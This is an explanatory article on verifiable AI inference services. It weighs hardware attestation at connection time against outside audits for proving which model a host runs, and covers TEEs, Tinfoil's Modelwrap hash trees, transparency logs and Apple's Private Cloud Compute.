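# Independent Evaluation of Verifiable AI Inference Services: Is Attestation at Connection Time Enough?

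## What a client checks on connecting, and what an audit of the running service adds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Running a large one takes expensive hardware, so many customers send their prompts to a company that hosts it. They pick the model by name and pay its listed price, but the text they get back doesn't prove which model generated it.

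The host has a motive to economise. It can answer a share of the requests with a cheaper model and bill all of them at the advertised rate, a practice known as model substitution. Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, point out that no single response gives the swap away. Even a host with no such intention has choices to make under the same name. Mei and colleagues examined 21 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' programs send requests, that all offered the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Ten advertised weights stored at 8 bits per number, two at 16 bits and three at 4 bits, while six stated no precision at all. Coarser rounding saves memory and can change the answers. One of the 21 also documented adding instructions of its own to customers' prompts. Tinfoil (2026), in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*, raises a further worry, that a host might shorten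 the amount of text the model can take in when traffic is heavy. (Tinfoil hosts open-weight models and sells proof of their identity, so it has an interest in the worry.)

Swaps can be cruder among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints run by "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model from its replies, and two that offered GPT-5 behaved more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. These resellers are a less reputable part of the market, so the results don't indicate how often established hosts swap models. Not every swap is fraud, either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as causes alongside misrepresentation.

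Some hosts now offer technical evidence of which software, and sometimes which model, produced an answer. A hosted model that comes with such evidence is called a verifiable inference service, where "inference" means running a trained model. The evidence can support a promise of model identity, meaning that customers get the model they asked for, and a promise of confidentiality, meaning that nobody at the host can read their prompts. A host could keep either promise while breaking the other, for example by sealing every prompt but running the wrong model, though the two are easy to confuse because the same hardware supports both. Much of the published work concerns confidentiality. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source design for private AI serving, grades that design and six earlier ones, including Apple's and Google's, on seven properties, but none of them covers which model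 weights the machine has loaded.

### Measurements and the hardware that signs them

Both promises rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties: even the operating system's kernel cannot reach the TEE's memory, debugging features are off inside it, and it can produce signed proof of the code it is running. In AI services, the TEE is often an entire virtual machine, with the processor encrypting all of its memory. Most of the model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, a separate chip that needs its own protected mode. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together because the GPU's protection relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between them.

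As the TEE starts up, the processor applies a hash function to the software and settings it loads. The function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single bit of the input produces a different string. The resulting string, called the measurement, identifies the software but does not describe it.

A measurement is therefore useless to a client that does not know what value to expect. *RFC 9334*, a common vocabulary for such systems from the internet standards body IETF, calls the expected value a "reference value" and lists older names for it, such as "golden measurements". The RFC gives the job of supplying these values to a separate role, typically filled by a manufacturer. AI services tend to work differently. The AI company Cohere, for example, publishes the expected measurements itself in signed releases, according to *Remote Attestation*, the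 documentation for its encrypted hosting product. The client is then comparing the provider's machine with the provider's own description of it, so the comparison is only as reliable as the client's grounds for believing that description. Cohere addresses this with a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source code into an identical program file and check whether the fingerprints match.

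An attestation is the hardware-signed report that carries the measurement. The signing key traces back to secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the key. Software that imitates a TEE has no such key.

### One connection, step by step

Cohere's documentation describes a single connection in unusual detail. A small program, the proxy, runs on the customer's own computers and does the checking. On AMD processors, it first sends the service a nonce, a random number generated for that connection. The reply has to incorporate the nonce, which stops an attacker from replaying a report recorded before the machine was compromised. Phala, which runs a gateway to models hosted in TEEs, warns its customers that a report fetched without a nonce does not establish that it is recent.

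The service returns signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, together with a public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can read messages encrypted with that public key. The proxy checks the CPU's signature against AMD's certificates and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. The proxy also confirms that debugging is off and that the GPU is in confidential mode, and it compares the measurements with the approved values.

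The evidence also includes the patch level of the TEE's firmware, and each client has to decide what to accept. The OpenPcc prototype's client accepts three statuses, including "OutOfDate", so a machine can pass this check with security updates missing.

Suppose all of this succeeds. The client still has no reason to think that the public key came from the machine that produced the report. Somebody sitting between the two could forward a perfectly genuine report and attach a key of their own. To rule this out, the TEE creates the key pair inside its protected memory and commits to the public half in a field of the report that the signature covers. In OpenPcc the client computes

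SHA-512(nonce ‖ public key)

where SHA-512 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. It then compares the result with the value in the signed report. An impostor's key gives a different hash, and the client drops the session. Without this step the rest of the procedure would prove that a sound machine exists somewhere and leave open whether the client is talking to it.

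Once all these checks pass, the proxy encrypts the prompt to the attested key and sends it. If any check fails, the proxy refuses to connect, as Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains; engineers call this failing closed.

The order differs slightly on Intel processors, where an attestation service run by Intel challenges the machine, appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, which the machine then shows to clients. The RFC calls this the passport model, because a border officer also accepts a passport without repeating the issuing authority's checks. The tokens last a few minutes and are reused partly for speed. In OpenPcc's tests, gathering and appraising fresh evidence took about two seconds, while the client's own three checks took 1.5 milliseconds. OpenPcc estimates that a token with a five-minute lifetime serves more than 200 requests, so "connection-time verification"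 can mean one check for many answers.

### From the name to the answer

A successful connection shows the client that it has reached a genuine machine running known software. Showing that the machine also runs the advertised model requires a longer series of links, called the model-identity chain.

1. The advertised name. The provider chooses this label, and the label alone binds nobody to anything. Two hosts can use it for different files.

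2. The published weight files. The name has to stand for particular files, such as one fixed version in the developer's repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A copy with coarser rounding is a different set of files.

3. The fingerprint of those files. This is a hash over the whole set, which anyone can recompute if the weights are public. With private weights, Tinfoil notes, customers can tell only that the model has stayed the same.

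4. Measured software that enforces the fingerprint. The CPU's measurement does not cover the weights, because the machine reads them from disk after it has started. Tinfoil gets round this by putting the expected fingerprint into the measured configuration and having the measured software reject any weights that do not match.

5. The hardware signature. The CPU signs the measurement. The GPU comes in either through evidence that the client sees, as at Cohere, or through the CPU: Tinfoil's machines test their own GPUs while starting and abort if the test fails.

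6. The connection key. The signed report has to cover the key that encrypts the prompt, or the client may be talking to some other machine.

7. Any gateway. Many services put a server between the client and the machine running the model, to route requests. OpenPcc's gateway handles only encrypted text and cannot read it. Where the gateway decrypts prompts or chooses the model machine, it takes over the client's job of checking what lies behind it. Phala states that its attestation report describes its gateway and does not describe every upstream model's environment. Tinfoil runs its gateway in a TEE and compiles into it a fixed list of which code repository belongs to which model, so that changing the list changes the gateway's own measurement.

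8. The answer. Phala adds that a valid hardware report does not by itself verify a particular response. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes that the TEE sign a receipt for each request, containing hashes of the weights, the prompt and the reply. This is one engineer's draft submitted to the IETF, and no standard yet requires such a receipt.

A strong check at one link does not make up for a gap at another. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that re-tests attested services every day, records a case from 5 May 2026 in which a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 silently went to a Qwen model. A client caught the switch because it had an unusually strict rule that the reported model name must equal the requested one. A client that required only a valid signature at link 5 would have accepted the response.

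That episode is a reason for clients to check more, but it also shows that their checks rely heavily on someone having thought of the right rule beforehand.

### What an audit can ask

A deployment audit examines the running service's code, settings, routing, updates and outputs over time. The auditors may be a security firm hired by the provider, or outsiders working from whatever the provider makes public. Automated public tools such as the registry do part of this work.

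| | Connection-time verification | Deployment audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The customer's own software | A security firm, an outside researcher or a public monitoring tool |
| When | Before the first prompt, and again when a cached result expires | Before launch, after updates, or at regular intervals |
| What they examine | Signatures, patch level, measurements and connection key of the machine that the client reaches | Source code, settings, routing, update history and samples of answers |
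| What they assume | The chips and the attestation service are sound, and the reference values stand for good code | The auditors saw the system that customers use, and nothing important has changed since |

The client's checks depend on substantial assumptions, which providers state. Cohere's *Security Model* requires customers to trust the CPU's and GPU's hardware and firmware and Intel's attestation service, and it does not cover attacks by someone with deep physical access to the machine. Auditors of the service's software usually have to trust the chips too, unless the audit also covers them.

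The connection check and the audit differ most in the period they cover. Tinfoil says, "Attestation measures launch state, not runtime state," while Cohere describes its regularly refreshed results as reflecting the environment's current state. Both descriptions are defensible, but Cohere's is easy to misread. A fresh nonce shows that the machine is running and signing now, but the fingerprints it signs date mainly from when it started. If an intruder exploits a bug at noon and alters a program in memory, the report at one o'clock can look exactly like the one from that morning.

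A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, and there may well be one. Cohere concedes that attested code "still has to be trustworthy". *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, makes the same distinction, arguing that users can authenticate the code inside a TEE but also need evidence that it deserves trust. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) is stricter, holding that attestation alone is insufficient unless users build and install the whole software stack themselves and the hardware is correct and open to review. Hardly any customer of an AI service could meet that condition. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict, treating signed files, measured builds and agreed policies as generally sufficient, though high-assurance deployments "may still call for" source review or a third-party audit. These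 sources disagree about how much unexamined code a customer should accept. The disagreement matters in practice, since Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity, in a service designed around attestation from the start.

An auditor can also check what has changed since the last audit. A client can detect new software by its new measurement, but only if the measurement covers that software. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the AI service Venice, for which he maintains an encrypting client. He found that the gateway assembles its code each time it starts, using a stored cache, rather than running one fixed program whose exact contents are measured. The code can therefore differ between two days while the measurement stays the same,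 and a client that compares measurements cannot detect the difference. Discovering this required a person to read the configuration. If a provider keeps its releases in a transparency log, a public record in which later changes can be detected, an auditor can at least reconstruct which versions the provider has announced.

Finally, a client's check covers only that client's own connection. It doesn't cover the machines that answer other customers, or show where the provider sends requests from software that never checks. That may be enough for one customer, but not for a regulator, a journalist or a large buyer who wants to know whether the provider keeps its advertised promise to everyone. A host that uses a different model for one request in ten leaves most requests unaffected, so an auditor has to collect many answers (Mei and colleagues use batches of 100 to 400) or get access to the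 routing. Even then, the findings can soon be out of date. The registry runs its probes daily at 13:17 UTC, and a provider can change a great deal between runs.

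## The view that the client's own check is enough

Because an audit starts to go out of date as soon as it ends, some providers conclude that customers should rely on the check made by the customer's own software. Tinfoil makes the fullest case for this. Customers build its code library into their programs. On every connection, the library fetches the expected measurement, compares it with the hardware-signed report and stops before sending any data if the two differ. Tinfoil also keeps evidence for later audits, but directs customers who want a real-time guarantee to the connection check. According to *Verification Types*, an older page of Tinfoil's documentation, the only reason to skip this check is that the client cannot perform it.

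Hosted services change quickly, so a report on last year's version may describe software that is no longer in use. For example, the company sol pbc hosts a model for users of its journalling program. In the same week that *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) described the service's safeguards, the company replaced its software image because the old one had a flaw in its kernel and another in the way the model server loaded media. An audit finished a week earlier would have covered the old image. A client's check also comes before the prompt leaves the customer's computer, whereas an auditor who finds in June that a host swapped models in March can't undo whatever customers did with the answers.

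Servan-Schreiber and Berra (2025), in *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil*, want the whole check to run on the customer's side so that nobody has to trust a third-party auditor. Tinfoil runs servers that relay and cache the evidence, but it argues that customers don't have to trust these servers, because AMD and the transparency log have signed the contents and the client checks those signatures itself. A dishonest cache could withhold the evidence but couldn't forge it.

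The title of NEAR AI's *Don't Trust. Verify* expresses the same attitude. NEAR AI sells access to models in TEEs and promises to attest each operation in real time. It also publishes tools that customers can use to do the checking. The tools generate a fresh nonce, verify the signature on Intel's CPU report, pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and confirm that the list of programs on the machine matches the measured one. Another tool checks a signature over hashes of the customer's request and the reply. For the programs' build records, however, the tools only confirm that an entry exists in a public log and leave the customer to read it.

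### Two meanings of "circular"

In August 2026, NEAR AI (2026) announced that Intel's attestation service would also appraise its machines. The company said that at most providers the operator both produces the evidence and checks it, which it called circular. Tinfoil uses the same word for relying on an outside attestation service to appraise the evidence.

NEAR AI's complaint applies to a provider that runs the check on its own servers and shows customers a green tick, not to a client that verifies the signatures on the customer's own computer. Tinfoil's complaint has some force, since a customer who accepts a verdict has to trust whoever issued it. But it has less force against Intel than against a firm with no other part in the system, because anyone relying on an Intel TEE already trusts Intel to have built it properly. Intel also offers proof that its verifier ran unmodified software,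 but Cohere describes that proof as attestations from Intel's own TEEs, so accepting it still means trusting Intel.

The dispute matters less for model identity than it seems. According to NEAR AI, Intel's token confirms that the TEE is genuine and unmodified and that its underlying components match the values Intel expects. The token does not establish whether the machine then loaded DeepSeek or Qwen.

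Tinfoil does accept some outside scrutiny. Its log records which program GitHub's servers built, but Tinfoil concedes that the log alone is not proof that this program matches the published source. Checking this requires rebuilding the image, which is too slow to do on every connection, so the company leaves it to occasional audits. Each of its TEEs also puts a hash of its attestation report into its web certificate, which is recorded in public certificate logs. In principle, an outsider could use those logs to trace every start of every machine, though Tinfoil offers no supported tool for this. So even the firmest holder of this view wants outsiders to be able to read and rebuild the code, but it objects to making customers depend on them while the service is running.

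### How Modelwrap covers weights that load later

To bring the weights under the launch measurement, Tinfoil uses an open-source tool called Modelwrap.

Whoever prepares the model first names a Hugging Face repository and a commit, which identifies one exact version. Modelwrap then downloads that version's files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and arranges the folders in a standard way.

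Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) then packs everything into a read-only disk image. Two people who pack the same version must get the same bytes for a comparison to be useful. Modelwrap therefore does the packing in a container, a self-contained software package, with fixed versions of the tools. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, a numbered specification sets the file layout.

Modelwrap builds a hash tree over this image. It splits the image into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte value, the root hash, remains.

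To include the root hash in the measurement, Tinfoil writes it into a configuration file and puts the SHA-256 hash of that file into the kernel command line, a short text of settings that the core of the operating system receives at startup. The CPU measures the command line, so its measurement depends, through the configuration file and the root hash, on every byte of the model. The configuration file is in a public GitHub repository, where an automated build computes the measurement that the machine should report and enters it in Sigstore, a public transparency log.

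When the model server reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and checks the result up the hash tree to the root. If the hashes don't lead to the expected root, the read fails, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and the server gets an error instead of the bad data. Tinfoil uses vLLM, a common open-source model server, and doesn't have to modify it because the check happens in the kernel. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect tampering with their system software.

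A malicious host could also alter the disk's header, which describes the hash tree. Tinfoil's code ignores this header. It takes the data size from the attested configuration and uses a hard-coded block size and hash function.

### Thirty-four million blocks

Tinfoil uses a model of 140 GB as its example. Dividing 140 billion bytes by 4,096 gives about 34.2 million blocks. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a block of the tree holds 4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes. This number is the tree's arity, the number of branches below each node. The company's introductory explanation joins the hashes in pairs, but the actual tree joins them 128 at a time, which keeps it shallow:

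| Level | Blocks of 4,096 bytes | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model image | 34,179,688 | Weights and accompanying files |
| 1 | 267,029 | A hash of each block of the image |
| 2 | 2,087 | A hash of each block in level 1 |
| 3 | 17 | A hash of each block in level 2 |
| 4 | 1 | A hash of each block in level 3 |

The root hash is the hash of the one block at level 4. Three levels would have been too few, since they can cover only about 2.1 million blocks (128³), while four can cover about 268 million (128⁴). To verify one block of the model, the kernel needs at most five hashes, one for the block itself and one at each level above it.

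The four levels total 269,134 blocks, or 1.1 GB. That is 0.79% of the model's size, which agrees with the overhead of about 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. Almost all of it is in level 1, which stores a 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes of the model (32 / 4,096 = 0.78%). The proportion is nearly the same for small and large models.

If the host changes one bit of the weights on disk, the hash of the affected block no longer matches its entry in level 1, and the read fails. The host could correct that entry too, but this changes the level 1 block, whose hash then no longer matches its entry in level 2. The host could keep correcting entries up to the single block at the top, but that block would then hash to the wrong root. Editing the root hash in the configuration file doesn't help, because the file would no longer match its hash in the kernel command line. If the host edits the command line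 too, the CPU signs a different measurement, and the customer's client rejects it unless Tinfoil has published that value, so the company can't swap the weights secretly.

Replacing the whole model would cause the same chain of mismatches. The example entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B in Tinfoil's documentation gives the data size as 62,578,683,904 bytes, which is exactly 15,277,999 blocks and about two bytes for each of the model's 31 billion numbers. A copy rounded to 4 bits per number would take up roughly a quarter of the space and have a different root hash. Anyone can pack the same commit themselves and check whether the root hashes match.

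In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, the check adds time mostly before the model starts answering. Packing, which each version needs only once, took 5 seconds for Gemma 3 270M (549 MB), 4 minutes 5 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B (183 GB) and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB). Loading a model from a fast disk, with nothing cached in memory, took about 80% longer with the check. Tinfoil plans to adopt improvements to dm-verity in Linux 6.19 that speed up such reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model answers at full speed because dm-verity is no longer involved. The weights are also no longer compared with the root hash, so keeping them intact depends on the GPU's protected mode.

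### Checking whole files at startup

A simpler design hashes each file once. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, use it in CORDE, a prototype that mainly records what an AI agent sends out of a TEE. They fix the model's version and the expected hash of each file inside a container image that the attestation covers. The machine downloads the model separately. A startup program then compares the files with the expected hashes, and vLLM may load the model only if they match. The check covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.

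Like Modelwrap, the startup check relies on measuring the expected hash at launch, along with some code that enforces it, but it doesn't need a hash tree or a special disk image. However, if the weights are on a disk that the host controls, the host can present the right weights for the check and then swap them before they are loaded. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for preferring a check on every read.

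The interval is harmless if the checked copy stays in the TEE's encrypted memory. Shiina and colleagues keep their inference containers' temporary files in memory, and their test machine had 320 GB of it. That is ample for the model they ran, Qwen3-32B, which takes up about 65 GB at 16 bits per number. Kimi K2, at 554 GB, would not fit. To check whole files for the largest models, a host needs either a very large protected memory or some other way of guarding the disk.

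### One token for the CPU and the GPU

The right weights must also run on a protected GPU, and the client has to rely on another component to confirm that they do. In CORDE, as at Tinfoil, the measured software on the CPU checks the GPU, and the client accepts the result.

*OpenPcc* gives the client the result through a method called composite attestation. The machine collects a signed report from the Intel CPU and another from the NVIDIA GPU and sends both to Intel's attestation service, which returns a single signed token covering the two. The client checks the token's signature and the connection key. It also checks the token's contents to confirm that debugging is off on both chips, that the GPU is the expected model and started securely, and that the fingerprint of the machine's firmware matches.

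Reusing tokens keeps this affordable. With *n* requests per token, the average cost of attestation per request is

2,032 / *n* + 1.53 milliseconds

that is, the token's cost shared among the requests, plus the client's own checks. This comes to about 22 milliseconds at 100 requests and 3.6 at 1,000. The designers also ran a small model, Llama-3 8B, with and without the protections. The median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.73%, and the speed of the rest fell by 3.78%. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a provider to leave the client's check out.

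The client's rules do not cover weight files, so a provider that also wanted to prove which model it runs would have to add something like Modelwrap or a startup check. Outsiders also cannot yet rebuild OpenPcc's machine image. The designers leave that and a transparency log to future work.

### Where the client gets its reference values

A client can perform every step correctly and still compare the measurement with the wrong value. According to jer and extro, sol pbc addresses this by compiling the reference values into the open-source client release that users install, so it cannot change what an existing client accepts without visibly shipping a new release to everyone.

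The client checks more than most clients do. It checks AMD's signature on the CPU's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted, and the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's root certificates. It also refuses firmware below a minimum version, whereas OpenPcc's client accepts out-of-date firmware. The machine then signs a second statement over a value that both ends derive from the live encrypted session. This shows that the session ends inside the machine the client just checked. The client fails closed and has no other service to fall back on.

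Fixed values have a drawback that became apparent in November 2026. Because users don't all update at once, the company kept the old image, with its known flaws, running alongside the new one. Even an up-to-date client could connect to either.

Tinfoil's library instead looks up the expected measurement in GitHub and Sigstore on each connection. Clients can therefore accept a fix from the company without being updated, but they will also accept any other properly signed release. A feature still in beta lets customers pin one release and refuse all others. Secret Network's *Trust Model* describes a compromise, in which the client comes with a list of expected measurements and downloads a newer list from GitHub if it receives a measurement that isn't on the list. This keeps the convenience but gives up the property sol pbc wanted.

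Visitors to Tinfoil's chat website download the checking program from Tinfoil's server at almost every page load. Servan-Schreiber and Berra cut the program from about 80 MB to just under 50 KB because the old version could delay the page by more than 15 seconds. They concede that a compromised server could still send a doctored copy to one chosen user, possibly without anyone noticing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, where Berra works, is developing a browser extension to check a site's code before it runs. Until the extension is released, the argument for the client's own check is considerably stronger for installed software than for a web page.

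### What has to be true for the check to suffice

The measurement has to cover everything that determines the answer. Modelwrap includes the weights, but a gateway can choose a different model before any weights are used. Bednar found that Venice's gateway reassembles its code each time it starts, which shows how much a fingerprint can miss. Tinfoil measures its gateway, which chooses the model when a customer asks for "auto".

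Someone also has to have examined the reference values. According to Tinfoil, when a customer names a model, its gateway looks up the repository assigned to that model and accepts the latest release there. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights under the same name, the new root hash would appear in the public record and the customer's client would connect as usual. The gateway publishes the release and measurement it currently accepts for each model, but a customer would have to check them to notice the change. Nobody outside sol pbc has rebuilt its image or audited its design; jer and extro plan to have both done after they close the gaps they know about. Shiina and colleagues write that users' trust in the code rests on their own review or on an audit by a third party they trust.

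The code has to be secure as well as recognized by the client. According to jer and extro, none of sol pbc's evidence covers what the software does after it boots. Their old image passed every check even though it had two known security flaws, and Trail of Bits' 28 findings at WhatsApp suggest that such flaws aren't rare.

The client's check also depends on the hardware working as intended. Tinfoil assumes that nobody can extract the signing keys from a chip, and *OpenPcc* excludes side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or memory traffic. A client can at least reject chips whose maker has revoked their certificates. AMD publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, but sol pbc's client doesn't yet check it.

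## The view that outsiders must inspect the running service

A client cannot test most of these conditions itself. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Andrew Miller (2026) wants outsiders to test them, using evidence that stays public. Miller publishes the daily registry of attested services and has reviewed Venice's service. His basic method is to collect a service's attestation evidence and look for any way the host could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without the attestation showing it.

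*Auditing a project*, Miller's guide for human and AI reviewers, starts after the client's evidence has tied the running machine to one version of the source code. The reviewer finds the service's promise, rewrites it as statements that must always hold, traces every input that could affect them and tries to break each statement on a local copy. One sample statement is that the prompt recorded in a receipt equals the prompt sent to the model. For model identity, the statement might be that every request for DeepSeek-V3.1 reaches weights with one particular root hash. A reviewer could misspell the name, restart the gateway halfway through a request or take the DeepSeek machine offline to see whether Qwen answers, which comparing hashes would not reveal.

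The hashes on the client's list usually come from the provider, too. The machines in Google's Private AI Compute service check one another's attestations against "internal reference values".

Customers could in theory read the code themselves. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues explain that customers would have to download the source code of the service and all its dependencies, review it all, compile it and compare the hashes. They call this impossible, because serious flaws turn up in code years after its release and cloud services often change weekly.

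They also describe an attack that a single client would struggle to notice. A provider, perhaps under pressure from a government, sends one user's requests to a TEE running a variant of the software that copies out the requests it receives. The variant has a valid attestation, the provider has signed it as a security update, and its answers look normal. Everyone else gets the ordinary version, so their checks don't help the victim. A host could use the same method to give one customer a cheaper model.

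### What a paid reviewer sees and what the public sees

A provider can commission a review by paying a firm and giving it private access, or allow public inspection by publishing its source code, program files and release history for anyone to examine.

Evaluators with private access can examine things that no publication would show. NCC Group (2025), for instance, read source code from Google's service. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers how Apple prepares the servers of Private Cloud Compute, which runs the larger models behind Apple's AI features. Each server must pass five validation checks to get a certificate, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one. EY tested Apple's controls over this process for the year to 30 April 2026 and found them effective. Reading Apple's published software could not have shown whether staff followed the procedure.

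EY's opinion, however, excludes the performance and integrity of the AI services, so it offers no assurance about which model answers a request. EY also did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some sites. The report is meant for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its research-device programme, and under a notice at the front, no one else may rely on it.

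A commissioned review may also describe a system other than the one in use. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), a revised version of *Confidential Computing Transparency*, points out that the published audits of Amazon's Nitro system give no technical guarantee that the audited designs match those in production. Public inspection is stronger here because an outsider can compare a live machine's measurement with the published one, and can keep doing so for every release after the paid firm has left. Outsiders also choose their own questions, whereas a firm works within an agreed scope. But they can't see unpublished code, staff permissions or the inside of the data centre. They can read a gateway's published source to learn which models it could send a request to, but they would need the provider's own records, if it keeps any, to count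 where last month's requests went.

The two forms can overlap. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) was a paid review for Phala, but the TEE software it covers is open source and the report lists the exact versions its two consultants examined, so anyone can review the same code.

For code that must stay secret, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the audit inside a TEE, which ties the findings to a hash of the source. With a similar proof of how the program was built, customers could check that a running machine uses code audited for a given property, without seeing the code. They would still depend on the audit having tested for the right property.

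### From source code to a dated release

Public inspection needs a chain of its own, running from the source that reviewers read to the machine that customers reach.

The first step is a reproducible build, in which the reviewer's compiled file must match the provider's bit for bit. The two files often differ because, for example, the build tools write the build time or a folder path into the program, or two computers list the same files in different orders. Developers have to remove each source of difference.

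In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications for TEEs and could not connect the measurement to source code for 105 of them, or 91%. Only 27 of the applications provided both source code and something to compare a build with. The researchers compiled 25 of these and matched the measurement for ten, three of them only with information that the developers had not published. Most of the sample came from a list of open-source projects for SGX, an older Intel technology, so the 91% figure is not an estimate for AI hosts, though the researchers found the same problem with newer TEEs. Ten of the 12 SGX developers they interviewed said that reproducibility was neither a priority nor a consideration during development.

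The gap matters even to reviewers who have private access. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists the lack of a reproducible image as a high-severity finding because it hinders third-party review.

*Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, calls reproducible builds ideal but often impractical. As a substitute, it describes building the program inside a TEE from an exact version of the source, with the hardware attesting to the result. *Kettle* (2026) adapts this method to secret source code. The person requesting the build checks the machine's attestation before sending anything, then gets a second attestation covering the record of the build. Anyone who relies on such a build has to trust the build machine, whereas they could check a reproducible build by repeating it.

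*Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that only the chip maker can rebuild the processor's microcode and its security processor's firmware, because both are closed source. They are the same for every user of the hardware, though, so a host can't vary them to attack one customer.

A reproducible build connects source to a file, but it doesn't show when the provider used that file or whether every customer got it. That is the job of the transparency log. In the design by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, it works like this:

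1. The provider signs a statement containing the new release's hash and submits it to the log.
2. The log's operator adds it to a hash tree, similar to the one that Modelwrap builds over a model's weights, and signs the root.
3. The operator returns a receipt, consisting of the signed root and the hashes needed to get from this entry to the root. With two branches at each node, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.
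4. The client checks that the attested measurement matches the statement, recomputes the root from the receipt and refuses to connect if either check fails.

A provider could still prepare a special version for one user. But that user's client would require a receipt, so the provider would have to enter the version in the public log under its own signature. A reviewer could then find it and ask what it was for.

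An old release with a known security hole also has a valid receipt. To stop a host from reverting to it, the provider can let entries expire, or the client can require proof that the entry was still the latest one a day ago. A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different people, so independent monitors need to compare what they see. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), WhatsApp's client checks measurements against a third party's ledger. Trail of Bits noted, however, that the scheme relied on one central party being honest and that one of its checks could fail silently. A log also doesn't help with events that never reach it, and Shiina and colleagues observe that the surrounding system must record everything relevant in the log that users inspect.

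If a release goes live as soon as it enters the log, reviewers can only catch a bad one after it is live. Upgrade notice means announcing a new version before it takes effect, so that reviewers have time to rebuild it, read the changes and warn customers. At a model host, reviewers could also recompute the root hash of the new weights before the host uses them to answer anyone.

However, urgent security fixes would also have to wait. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* suggests letting reviewers read only the changes, or releasing the fix immediately with a signed promise that an outside reviewer will certify it by a stated date. The second option removes the advance warning but makes a missed review easy to spot.

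A client can also impose the delay itself. NEAR AI records changes to its software's configuration on a public blockchain, and a client called hermes-agent refuses the changed software until someone reviews and accepts the new values. In Miller's registry, this counts as enough because NEAR AI's inference machines keep no private data between requests, so the new version cannot read anything from a user who has stopped connecting.

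### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that links public inspection to a check by the user's device. Apple publishes the measurements of all code running on its servers in an append-only log. The device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. Apple could still run unlogged software on a server, but users' devices would not send requests to that server.

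The company also promised to publish the program files of every production build, including the operating system and the firmware that starts the machine. In October 2024 it released a research environment, described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Anyone with a recent Mac and 16 GB of memory can check the log's consistency, download a release, boot it in a virtual machine, run demonstration models on it and modify the software. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to execute unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

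Trail of Bits looked at the design in June 2024, before these tools were public, and called it "far better than many other existing designs" (*PCC*, 2024).

Apple's system still falls short of the full chain. Apple has released source code only for certain components, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole image and have to study much of it as compiled machine code. Apple also undertakes to publish a build's files only within 90 days of logging its measurement, or once a relevant software update is available if that comes sooner. A new version could therefore handle prompts for weeks before any outsider can inspect it, although the log prevents Apple from later denying that it used that version.

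Nor is model identity the main promise. Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code, but its bounty categories concern leaked data and unauthorised code, and none specifically covers answering with the wrong model. (Apple says that it will consider any other report with a significant impact on the service.)

In mid-2026 Apple extended the scheme to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same publication of program files, along with research access to live servers and an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use. The protections were to arrive gradually during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

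### Stages, levels and green ticks

Few hosts offer anything as elaborate, and Miller grades what they do offer in stages. Roughly, customers of a Stage 0 service still have to trust its operator. At Stage 1, a reviewer has worked through a checklist and found no obvious way for the operator to break the promise unseen. The checklist calls for a public record of the attested code, a code measurement that outsiders can reproduce, notice of upgrades, and the absence of backdoors and debugging access. *Is private inference real yet?* had these verdicts beside its automated results in May 2026:

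| Service | Automated result | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with hermes-agent | Gaps for every model | Stage 1 | Public record of changes, and a client that refuses unreviewed ones |
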